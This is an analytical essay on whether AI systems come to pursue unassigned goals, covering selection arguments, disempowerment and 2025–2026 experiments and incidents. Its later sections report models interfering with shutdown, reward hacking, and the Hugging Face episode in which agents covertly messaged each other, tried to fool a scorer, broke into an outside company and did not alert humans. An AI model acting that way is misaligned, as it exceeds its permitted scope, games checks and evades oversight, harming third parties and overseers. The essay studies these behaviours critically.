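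When motivations tie, selection has nothing to say. "Go right" and "get the coin" tied perfectly on the original levels, and Langosco and colleagues think that in such cases the result depends mostly on which goal the network and its training algorithm find easier to learn. The ties include the case that matters most for control, since a model that behaves well in order to gain influence later can match a helpful one on every sound test. Selection on behaviour is therefore better at telling us which motivations training will weaken than which one it will leave in charge. (Companies and users also select among whole systems when they decide which to keep, and this may favour different traits.)

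### Do long tasks require wanting?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the institute that Yudkowsky co-founded, think we can predict something about the result without knowing these details. They make the argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, part of the book's online supplement. It goes roughly like this:

1. (Obstacles) Very hard tasks, such as curing ageing, throw up problems that nobody can list in advance.
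2. (Persistence) A system can succeed at such tasks only if it keeps finding new ways towards the same result when the old ones fail.
3. (Demand) AI companies will go on training systems to do harder tasks.
4. (Wrong target) Persistence helps a system to succeed in training even if what it persists towards isn't quite what its trainers had in mind.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that companies will therefore end up with machines that doggedly pursue things nobody asked for. They are describing how the machines will behave, not claiming that they will feel determined. The chess computer Deep Blue, for example, played to win without any passion for the game.

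They are fairly careful about Persistence, allowing that some simple drug might cure Alzheimer's disease and that future systems might find it through better intuitions about drugs. They think curing cancer is more likely to require a driven system, and they are most confident that treating ageing would require one. For Wrong target, they argue from evolution. Our ancestors did well because they wanted hot meals and sharper axes for their own sake, rather than as a way of having more descendants. These desires still led to more descendants until people became clever enough to invent birth control.

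The first three premises are plausible, since a system that gives up at the first failed experiment won't cure many diseases. But they establish only that capable systems will be goal-directed, not that they will choose their own goals. Suppose a company asks a model to plan a cure for one disease, then the next day asks it to do the same for another, and the model works around every obstacle both times. The company chooses the goal and can change it by changing the instruction. In that sense, even a long task doesn't require the model to have goals of its own.

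Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that persistence is hard to confine. A system that has learned to get around every obstacle may treat a person who interrupts it as one more obstacle. They point to a computer security exercise in which OpenAI's model o1 behaved in a driven way, although OpenAI had trained it to solve puzzles in general rather than to hack. This reply has some force and fits Omohundro's reasoning about the chess robot, but it supports a worry only about instrumental goals, which should end when the task ends. It also assumes that training rewards getting past obstacles more than stopping when told to, and developers can reward both.

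So the conclusion about unwanted goals depends on Wrong target, and the comparison with evolution is weak support for it. Unlike evolution, engineers can look ahead, notice that a system has learned the wrong goal, and change the training conditions. In CoinRun, they needed to alter only 2% of the levels. The experiments are better evidence, but they support both sides, because the agents did learn the wrong goal whenever nobody had thought to vary the relevant feature of the training levels.

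One way to find out which kind of persistence a system has is to give it a long task and, halfway through, tell it to stop or do something else. If its persistence depends on its instructions, it should drop the first task at once. But doing so in a familiar situation might not show how it would behave elsewhere, since the CoinRun agents did exactly what their trainers wanted on every level that resembled their training levels. The interruption would have to come in a situation unlike any in the system's training, preferably when stopping would mean losing most of what it had been working towards.

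## Competition, selection and dependence, 2023 to 2026

Training shapes a single system's motivations, but companies also choose between systems, copying some and retiring others. Hendrycks (2023), of the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that these choices will favour AI agents that preserve themselves, gain power and deceive people. (An AI agent is a language model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a task with little supervision.) Hendrycks thinks this can happen among ordinary companies that still have customers, as well as among companies in space like those in Moravec's story.

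He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires genes or living things. The members of a population must differ (variation), later members must resemble earlier ones (retention), and some variants must spread faster than others (differential fitness).

Hendrycks expects variation because customers want different things. One company may tell its agent never to break the law, while a less scrupulous one tells its agent not to get caught. The retention condition is easy to meet because developers build new models from old ones or reuse the data and designs that worked. Even imitating a rival counts as retention, as when people abandoned Microsoft's Internet Explorer and Microsoft moved to a browser based on the same technology as Google's Chrome.

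As for differential fitness, being useful helps an agent spread, but so does seeming useful, and so does being hard to switch off. Suppose a warehouse company runs equal numbers of two scheduling programs that do the job equally well. One stands alone. The other also runs the payroll and the loading doors, so retiring a copy causes a week of trouble. Each month the managers retire 10% of the standalone copies and 5% of the entangled ones, and they fill the gaps by copying whatever is still running. After 50 months, the entangled copies outnumber the others by

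(0.95 / 0.90)⁵⁰ ≈ 15 to 1

Nobody chose entanglement, and neither program has any wish to survive.

Hendrycks expects competition to strengthen this effect. People check an agent's work carefully at first, but after months without needing to correct it, the company drops the checks to save money. It then replaces detailed instructions with open-ended ones and gives the agent a bank account or the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to do this lose to their competitors. Once agents design their own successors, millions of generations could pass within a human lifetime, and the original designers' intentions would matter less and less.

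Hendrycks calls the winning traits "selfish", by which he means that they spread an agent's information at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. The word makes his conclusion sound closer to the old fear of machines with needs than it is. He says that an AI which takes over a task and leaves somebody jobless is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts an AI that helps people build cleverer AIs if these happen to be harder to interpret. By this definition, the entangled scheduling program and the power loom are both selfish. Such behaviour can take a good deal of control away from people, but it is very different from scheming to keep running. Hendrycks's argument leads to that kind of scheming only if some agents resist being switched off more than others do and companies keep the ones that resist.

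### Evolution or breeding?

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich doubt that companies would keep selfish AI systems. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. Breeders have selected many dogs for meekness and obedience, and people often kill a dog that attacks them, or at least stop it from breeding.

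Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks changes definitions partway through his argument. He uses Lewontin's broad conditions to show that AI will undergo natural selection, but his evidence that natural selection produces selfishness comes from animals that nobody was breeding, such as lions that kill the cubs of rival males. Boudry and Friederich use a finer scale from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, on which a process can be more or less Darwinian. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit from a few parents, differ from them slightly, and reproduce without outside control. AI engineers borrow ideas from rival products and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Most importantly, they decide which systems to copy and release, and that decision would determine which traits spread even if variation were random.

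The warehouse company can breed its software too. If a monthly audit finds and removes another 10% of the entangled copies, the ratio of entangled to standalone copies falls by 5% a month, and after 50 months the standalone copies outnumber the entangled ones 13 to 1. If the audit catches only 5%, the two versions stay almost level. Selection can therefore favor either version, depending on whether people notice the entanglement and object to it.

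An agent that understood how people were selecting agents might hide the traits they disliked. Boudry and Friederich answer that it would need selfish motives before it had any reason to hide them, so deception can't explain where the selfishness came from. This reply works against a purely Darwinian account, but unwanted goals can also come from training, as they did in the CoinRun agents, without any competition between products. An agent that could plan might have a reason to conceal such a goal. Boudry and Friederich don't rule this out, but they set it aside as not Darwinian and admit that the distinction would be "a small consolation" after a catastrophe.

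Boudry and Friederich also deny that competition between companies has to make products more dangerous. Airlines, for example, compete on their safety records. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Regulators have far more uses to cover with AI than with aeroplanes, and engineers understand AI's inner workings less well. But they think neither difference makes selection blind, because farmers bred crops for thousands of years without knowing what a gene was.

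The airline example is less reassuring about traits that make software hard to remove. Passengers notice crashes and don't want them, but a company may be happy with entangled software for years, because the problem appears only when somebody tries to remove it. Boudry and Friederich also warn that "domesticated" does not mean safe. An army could breed AI systems to be lethal, just as people have bred dogs to fight.

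Hendrycks and his critics, Boudry and Friederich, agree about one case. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing time and money, Boudry and Friederich would expect them to eventually resist being switched off. They call this "going feral", like a domestic animal that escapes and chooses its own mates. They add that very intelligent systems would probably plan their own evolution, so selection still wouldn't be blind. Even if they are right, this wouldn't reassure anyone worried about control, because AI systems would be directing the selection instead of humans.

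In April 2026 Luc Steels, who had built self-recharging robots in the 1990s, joined the biologists Müller and Szathmáry in warning, in *Evolvable AI*, that AI capable of evolving might arrive soon. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection comes from an open environment. Boudry replied that they had overstated how close the dangerous kind of evolution was. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), the three answer that breeding can go wrong too, because people will have to judge complex systems by their behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare but catastrophic failures. This is a serious problem for breeders, since a company whose audits miss half the entangled copies makes no progress against them. The reply also cites reports of AI systems copying themselves, though it says evolution did not produce this ability.

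In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that people will see only a system's surface, as they did with dogs, and supports a ban on releasing agents that replicate themselves. Such a ban would need a way to identify the systems it covers. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) call for measurable signs that a deployment has become able to evolve. They want regulators to examine the whole system around a model, because that system may be able to copy itself even if the model can't.

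### Drexler on what training selects for

Eric Drexler questions whether AI development selects for survival. He published *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* in November 2025 and revised it in January 2026 as *The Resource Frame*.

Evolution selects whole organisms, and one that dies without offspring contributes nothing to later generations. AI developers instead select parts and methods, such as network settings that reduce errors, designs that learn efficiently, and data that produces the behaviour they want. Even a poor intermediate version of a network is useful, because the training algorithm uses its errors to adjust the settings. None of this rewards a system for continuing to exist. Drexler therefore expects "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when given a task. For example, a fleet of systems can pool what its members learn without any member having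 a reason to avoid being switched off.

Drexler allows that in some contexts a model may still act as if it wanted to survive, because it has learned from the writing of people who did. He thinks these patterns are easier to change than an animal's drive to survive, because they don't organise everything else the system does. That is plausible, but an agent could still block a shutdown by imitating characters in novels.

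Boudry goes further and argues that a model's deception is only apparent, like its declarations of love, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether the deception works. But the spread of a commercial model can depend on this. If a company releases models that do well in safety tests and retrains those that do badly, a model that misleads its testers is more likely to end up in use.

Drexler says the arguments for instrumental convergence are correct given their conditions, but that people often leave out the condition that a system must act on final goals. A system can reason about goals without acting on them. For example, a model that lists ways a chess robot might avoid being unplugged isn't trying to stay switched on. But Drexler grants that systems can come to pursue goals or protect themselves through reinforcement learning, through imitating people, or because developers build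 them to maintain their goals over time or leave them to maximise a company's profits. He calls the result "contingent agency" and thinks developers can avoid it. The revised essay also says that AI systems can and do behave in goal-directed ways, so its new title suits it better than the old one.

Drexler thinks the burden of proof falls mainly on people who fear autonomous AI. In his view, they must show that every sufficiently capable system becomes dangerous, while he needs to show only that some designs stay safe. This is the wrong burden for answering Hendrycks, who can accept that safe designs exist because he predicts that competitors will build less safe ones and win. An answer to him must give some reason to think companies will choose the safe designs, such as laws that require them or customers who insist on them.

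### What would make selection favour persistence

As Drexler and Boudry say, a company usually decides which systems to train, copy and delete, and pays for the computers they run on. Selection would favour persistence much more strongly if systems could copy themselves without permission, pass their differences on to later copies, and pay for their own computing.

Imagine an agent that earns $120 a month from odd jobs online and spends $100 of it on computing. If it saves the rest, then after five months it can pay for a copy's first month, and from then on the copy supports itself. If every copy does the same, the number doubles every five months, and after five years there are

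2¹² = 4,096 agents

An equally capable agent that sends its $20 a month to its owner, as instructed, is still just one agent. The savers don't need any desire to multiply, since perhaps a fault in their payment software stops the money from reaching their owners. But as they fill the market, jobs will become scarcer and the agents that are best at holding on to money will last longest. Selection would then produce something much closer to the "needs" of the original argument, unless people could find the agents and cut off their computing or their accounts.

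Persistence could also spread even if people kept full control of copying. Hendrycks expects some AIs to develop human traits that appeal to our compassion. If customers complain loudly enough when a company tries to retire a chatbot they regard as a friend, the company will keep it running and may build others like it. Drexler worries that selection for AIs that please people could weaken people's judgement, as social media feeds that maximise engagement have done. Such selection could also weaken his claim that nothing selects for persistence, because people tend to keep what pleases them.

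### Losing influence by no longer being needed

The company with the entangled scheduling program has lost some control even though the program has no goals of its own. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that something similar could happen to whole societies. Kaczynski also expected people to lose control through dependence on machines, but he didn't explain why the outcome would be bad. Kulveit and colleagues' explanation is that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well because they need people to function, and may stop serving people once AI can replace them.

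People influence these systems deliberately when they vote or boycott a company. They also influence them just by being needed. This is easy to overlook because every society so far has depended on its people.

People matter to the economy both as workers and as customers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and pay for labour makes up about 60%. Companies grow, ship and roast coffee because people have money to buy it, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. If AI does the work instead, the money goes elsewhere, and production shifts to whatever that money buys.

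Firms would have several reasons to replace employees with AI. They can copy an AI, but they have to train every new employee. Employing people also brings payroll taxes, minimum wages and safety rules, few of which have an equivalent for AI. And people who expect a machine to take over their job have less reason to learn it, so there may be nobody else to do the work by the time the machine arrives. Kulveit and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which wages rise and then collapse before machines can do every task. If the model is right, high wages would be weak evidence that people were safe.

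They distinguish two possible outcomes. People might stay rich while directing a shrinking share of the economy, or AI businesses might outbid them for land and energy, leaving them unable to afford food and housing.

The argument about culture is that AI could remove a limit on harmful ideas. A belief that ruins the communities that hold it has tended to disappear with them. But if AI systems can write, recommend and respond to cultural products, an idea could spread among machines whatever it did to people. Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about it, and these texts entered the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting can now make models from other companies behave the same way. Machines can therefore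 help preserve a cultural pattern, but people spread this one because they found it fascinating, so it is weak evidence that a culture could continue without them.

States need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Kulveit and colleagues point to countries that live on oil revenue, whose governments tend to depend less on their citizens and answer to them less. They expect the same of governments that live on taxes from AI companies. Even a dictator needs police officers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated police would have less to fear from a refusal, and could use AI surveillance to stop a protest before it began.

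These systems might not keep each other in check. A government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on the government for money, while the government would no longer depend on them for taxes. Companies could also spend part of their profits on lobbying against the tax. In this account, people as a whole could lose influence even if each AI did exactly what its owner asked.

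Kaczynski thought that switching the machines off would become ruinous, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) explains how the harm from doing so could keep growing. Once machines set the pace of business, everyone needs more machines to keep up.

### Can people keep their influence?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped when machines could do half of all work, people would be needed less, but companies would still need staff and customers, and states would still need taxpayers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) argues that people will probably face competition from teams of people and AI assistants before they face it from AI alone. For a time, then, some people would gain influence by using AI, and they might use that influence to protect everyone else's or only their own.

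*How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic about politics. It proposes a corporate form for AI agents and considers the objection that this would speed up disempowerment. It answers that governments can redistribute money to people who lose their jobs, and that people will still be able to elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that a vote counts for less when a government doesn't need the voters. But Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy, and retired people have a lot of political influence in many countries although few employers need their labour. These examples suggest that institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them. They don't show that institutions would survive if nobody's labour were needed, since Norway and pensioners both still rely on working citizens.

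*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) uses a bargaining model to argue that people wouldn't keep enough leverage over much more capable AI. In the model, people can hold on to the share of resources they need only while AI would lose more than that share from losing their help and fighting a conflict combined. Suppose people need 10% of all resources, and AI would lose 8% without their help and another 5% in a conflict. The total is 13%, so people can keep their share. If AI comes to depend on people less and would lose only 2% without their help, the total falls to 7% and they can't.

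This model turns a vague worry into a condition that people could try to meet, for instance by keeping some essential work in human hands. But it assumes that AI wants what people have, which brings back the machines with goals of their own that Kulveit and colleagues' argument did not need. Under the model, laws that still bound AI would protect people even after they had lost their leverage, so the disagreement with *How to Count AIs* is mostly about whether such laws could last.

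*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. Most passengers don't know how to run a railway, but they can complain, take the bus or vote for a different transport policy. If people can still change results they dislike, they can hand over a great deal of work to AI without necessarily losing control.

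### How much have people handed over?

Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how many major corporate decisions are made mainly by AI and how much money AI spends without supervision. The best-known delegation figure of 2026 covers only one company's AI research and development. In September, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of this work at the company in August, up from less than 1% in February.

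Anthropic is reporting on itself and used its own models to make the ratings. The figure also covers work that Claude leads under human supervision, which is different from unsupervised work. A supervisor who understands the results and can stop a project still controls it, even if a model did nearly all the work.

The speed of the increase is more worrying than the level. If the amount of research and the number of supervisors had stayed the same, each supervisor would have had more than 26 times as much AI-led work to check in August as in February. Hendrycks predicts that people will relax their checks when months go by without a correction, but the share of work that Claude leads doesn't show whether this is happening. It would help to know how often supervisors overrule the model, and whether they catch mistakes planted as a test.

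Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that, according to OpenAI, more than half of the company's successful agent tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range required human intervention. People were evidently still involved in those tasks, but an agent that needs help with a task doesn't necessarily need permission to do it.

Outside the AI companies, the pressure to delegate looks weaker than Hendrycks or Kulveit and colleagues suggest. *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on operating profit had stayed at 37%. If companies that held back were already losing to those that delegated, we would expect that share to rise. Holding back may put companies at a much greater disadvantage as agents improve,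 but in 2026 most could probably still keep people in charge without serious harm to their business.

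## What AI agents do without direction: tests and incidents, 2024 to 2026

If most companies can still keep people in charge, the next question is what their agents would do if people stepped back. Since 2025, researchers have tested this fairly directly by giving language models no task or letting them choose one. In 2026, there were also incidents in which agents went far beyond their tasks.

In each case, the agent's goal might come from the task, from elsewhere in the prompt (everything the model reads before it responds), or from training. The early argument was about goals that nobody assigned. For a language model, this mostly means goals from training, because a model with no training and no prompt does nothing.

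### Agents with nothing to do

*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) describes the test closest to the early argument. Szeider ran six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI three times each without a task. Each run lasted ten cycles. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote itself a note, and the software restarted it with that note. The agent could store memories and send messages to a human operator, but it couldn't run code or act on anything outside the experiment.

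All 18 agents found something to do. Seven started projects, seven philosophised about their own nature, and four ran experiments on themselves. In one run, OpenAI's o3 studied ant colonies, devised a new version of an algorithm based on ant trails, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it worked through the code step by step and found four bugs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to predict its own first action in the next cycle and got it wrong.

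o3 chose to study ants itself, but Szeider had described the agent in the prompt as "designed for continuous exploration" and told it that it had to choose what to explore. By picking a topic and exploring it, the agent was roughly following the prompt. We would learn more from a second set of runs in which the prompt explicitly allowed the agent to do nothing.

Presgraves's Idle-Gap Test is stricter than Szeider's study because it removes scheduled triggers as well as tasks. Szeider's software restarted the agent after every cycle, and without those restarts each run would have ended after the first response. Szeider's study is therefore better evidence about how models fill in a vague instruction than about whether they act without any instruction.

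How they fill it in does seem to come from training. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 turned into projects, while all three runs of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. If we shuffled the 18 results at random, the chance that those six OpenAI runs would all land among the seven projects is

C(7, 6) / C(18, 6) = 7 / 18,564 ≈ 1 in 2,650

This overstates the case a little, because Szeider defined the patterns after seeing the runs. Szeider also kept every model's temperature, which controls how much chance enters into its choice of words, at 0.2 or lower. Three runs of one model would tend to resemble each other anyway. (Grok 4 nevertheless produced all three patterns at a temperature of zero.)

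No agent asked for more time, tools or abilities, complained about its tools, or tried to keep running after its session. This counts against Warwick's prediction of a will to survive, but not heavily, because the agents had few ways to act on such a will, though they could have asked the operator for more time or tools.

### Choosing from a menu

Szeider's agents could pursue anything they could write about, which makes their choices hard to compare with anyone else's. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared the goals that models and 175 people chose from a short list. The models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained further on psychology experiments. Each model did the task 50 times.

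The task was a game about brewing potions. In each of 144 rounds, the player chose one of six potions, guessed a recipe of two or four ingredients, and found out whether it worked. A surprise test then covered all six potions and two new ones whose recipes a player could infer from the others. People received no extra reward for learning recipes, so any effort they made to learn came largely from their own interest.

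People got 40% of their recipes right during the game and 64% in the test on the original potions. They tended to work out one recipe after another and then rehearse them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people during the game, but their scores fell in the test because they had found a recipe that worked and kept using it.

One of the measures in the study is the entropy of a player's choices,

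H = −Σ p ln p

where p is the share of rounds spent on each potion. A player who brews only one potion scores 0. One who spends half the rounds on a favourite and a tenth on each of the other five scores 1.50, and one who divides the rounds equally scores 1.79, the maximum. People averaged 1.67, and most models scored lower.

Gemini came closest to people. It cycled through the potions and got almost everything right in the test on the original six. Asking the models to act like the human participants made little difference.

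Molinaro and colleagues describe GPT-5 and Qwen3's behavior as reward hacking. That label assumes that the real goal was to learn, but the players didn't know a test was coming. A player who thinks the goal is to brew potions successfully has a good reason to keep brewing the one they know. The human players may have found this repetition boring, as one of Schmidhuber's curious agents would.

The models could only choose among the six goals the game supplied. Training probably shaped their choices, since runs of the same model varied much less than people did. Some of the resulting preferences were trivial. Most of the models favoured whichever potion was listed first, though GPT-5 showed no such bias and Qwen3 preferred later ones.

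This is more relevant to Handover than to the idea of a machine with needs, because people already ask models what to do as well as how to do it. If millions of people took the same model's advice about which goals to pursue, they might end up with a narrower range of goals than they would have chosen for themselves, without anyone intending it.

### Is the agent pursuing the goal?

An agent can choose a goal without being very good at pursuing it, or act as if it had a goal it doesn't have. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these cases by looking at a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, to move through a grid one square at a time to reach a goal square. They used 30 combinations of grid size and wall density,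 with ten grids for each combination and ten runs per grid.

The model made more mistakes on larger grids and grids with more walls. Rotating a grid, reflecting it, or swapping the start and the goal made no significant difference. This is what we would expect of a goal-directed system.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. On grids with two equally good routes, it picked up a useless key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal less often on these grids than on the same grids without a key (71% versus 76%).

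The prompt specified the goal square but gave the model no reason to collect a useless key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. Langosco and colleagues' agent also collected keys it didn't need, but it had trained on that very game, while the language model seems to have picked up the habit elsewhere. A tendency from training can compete with an assigned goal, though here the model usually followed the assigned goal.

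The researchers trained a second, much smaller network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. It identified about 70% of squares correctly, and its best guesses for the positions of the agent and the goal were off by less than two steps on average. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. The model may have made these moves because its internal map was wrong, while still aiming for the right place.

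This is a clever way to tell ignorance from indifference, but the 58% needs a baseline. On open ground, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so a move that is wrong on one map has a good chance of being right on another. The researchers could explain more moves by allowing up to ten possible positions for the agent and the goal, but this also makes more moves count as right.

Finding information in a model also does not show that the model uses it. When Arghal and colleagues directly altered the model's internal activity, its moves changed only if they altered every layer of the network at once. They leave open whether the information they found influences the model's moves. The method is still worth developing, because behaviour alone reveals little about a model's motives.

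### Preferences nobody wrote down

Mazeika and colleagues looked for goals that no prompt had supplied. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), they showed language models many pairs of outcomes, asked which one each model preferred, and used the answers to estimate a utility for every outcome. They treated each utility as a bell curve with an average μ and a variance σ², so that the probability of choosing x over y is

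P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

where Φ is the standard function that turns a distance on a bell curve into a probability. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0, and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

No set of utilities fits answers that express circular preferences, like those of Omohundro's driver. Mazeika and colleagues found that utilities fit the answers of more capable models better. Some preferences were ones no developer would have chosen. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that it valued lives in some countries more than in others.

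This is the best evidence so far that training can give a model something like values that nobody assigned. But a model can have preferences without having goals. It may rank outcomes when asked and still do nothing to bring about the ones it ranks highest.

Researchers also disagree about how stable the preferences are. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell tested models on questions about cultural values and found that the answers varied a good deal with the format of the questions. They concluded that small changes in method could change the result of an evaluation. The potion game supports this conclusion, since a model that favours the first item on a list may give a different answer when the list changes. Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions in both orders and combined the answers. This prevents a habit of choosing the first option from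 looking like a preference, but makes it look like indifference.

In a more dramatic example from Szeider's study, models rated their own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a mature human's). Grok 4 gave itself a 1. When Szeider replaced its history with that of a Claude Sonnet 4 agent and asked again, its ratings averaged 9.3. The questions were about consciousness rather than preferences, but the results show how closely a model's description of itself can follow the text it has just read.

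The consistency that Mazeika and colleagues found is still real. Random answers wouldn't fit a set of utilities, and they wouldn't fit better as models improved. But answers can be consistent within one kind of questionnaire and still predict little about what the model does elsewhere. The natural next step is to give agents real work in which acting on a supposed preference would mean giving something up, and see whether they act on it.

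### The shutdown dispute

In 2025 Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that several language models sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, re-examined the result in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They pointed out that the models had instructions to complete the task and to allow the shutdown, but that the instructions didn't make clear which mattered more. When the researchers added that allowing the shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped interfering.

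If these models had valued survival for its own sake, we wouldn't expect a clearer instruction to make such a difference. The result fits much better with the idea that they resisted shutdown so they could finish the task. In that case, the goal came from the user, and resisting shutdown was a means to that goal, as it was for Yudkowsky's traffic controller.

Ambiguous instructions may not explain every case. Palisade later reported that some models still interfered when explicitly instructed not to, although how often depended heavily on the wording. Training is a likely cause, because a model that has been rewarded for finishing thousands of tasks might give too much weight to finishing the next one, whatever its instructions are.

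The experimenters could help settle this by letting the model finish its last problem before starting the shutdown. A model that was only protecting its task would then have no reason to interfere. If the model still interfered, a drive to survive would be a more plausible explanation.

### What chimpanzees can teach us about evidence

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that research on AI "scheming" is repeating an old mistake. Scheming means covertly pursuing goals that an AI system's developers did not intend. The paper compares this work with 1970s research on whether apes could learn sign language. Researchers who were fond of their animals reported remarkable combinations of signs. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of the signs copied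 what a teacher had just signed.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that studies of scheming rely too much on striking anecdotes and often lack control conditions. They also think researchers are too quick to describe a model's output in terms of what it wants or believes. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's experiment shows why controls matter, since one added sentence changed the most natural reading of the behaviour.

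In Szeider's study, the human operator seems to have prompted one of the Opus 4.1 agents, much as Nim's teachers prompted him. Just after the operator mentioned being mortal, the agent concluded that limited time is what gives an exchange its meaning. Szeider presents this as the agent's most significant insight. He does not claim that the agents are conscious, but readers would probably be less impressed by the conclusion if they also saw what the operator had said.

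The critique also has limits. Without a control, we don't know why a model did something, but it still did it. If a model disables its off switch because it misread an instruction, it still won't turn off. In most of the experiments that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, researchers had set up a situation to see whether a model would misbehave, but in July 2026, agents misbehaved on a large scale when nobody was trying to make them.

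### The intrusion at Hugging Face

That month, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task an agent has to break into a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had reduced safeguards. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another.

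About 1,200 of the agents found a way to leave each other messages, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Some 700 later helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype not intended for release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

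In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had attacked an outside company, Hugging Face, to look for answers that would let them pass the test. METR's explanation is slightly different. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of its tasks are impossible, because the specified flaw doesn't allow anyone to break in. Agents with impossible tasks soon worked out what data they were supposed to hand in, but they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for getting the data in the wrong way. They spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked and how to fool it, and they hoped that Hugging Face's systems would contain clues.

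METR used AI to tag the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack. An agent could receive several tags.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
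| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The main reason seemed to be to understand the scorer in about 60 of the 100, and to find solutions or records in about 30. METR did not have time to check these tags in detail and says the two motives were often hard to separate. So *Fortune*'s account had some basis but was incomplete.

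The agents were also wrong about the scorer. Hundreds of them broke into a company to get around a check that OpenAI hadn't set up, when they could have passed just by handing in the data.

### Where the agents' goals came from

The agents acted this way partly because OpenAI had asked them to succeed at ExploitGym, and information about the scorer was a means to that end. This is an example of instrumental convergence, since login details and computing infrastructure would have been useful for almost any goal the agents had.

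But the task alone can't explain what the agents did, because its instructions said they could use only the specified flaw and would fail if they used anything else. An agent trying to do the task as instructed would have reported that it was impossible. These agents acted more as if their goal was a passing score, which we would expect if training had rewarded passing scores, including some earned dishonestly. That explanation is plausible, but METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

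The agents often recognised that they were going too far. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another asked whether it could email a real researcher to get access to a dataset, and a third vetoed the idea as social engineering, even though these agents were already using computing resources that others had broken into. METR found that ethical concerns like these rarely changed what the agents did.

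Andrew's reply to Warwick relied on loyal machines siding with humans, and the agents' behavior in this attack counts against it. More than 90% of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began soon joined in. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them did. One reasoned that reporting the exposed login details wasn't its task.

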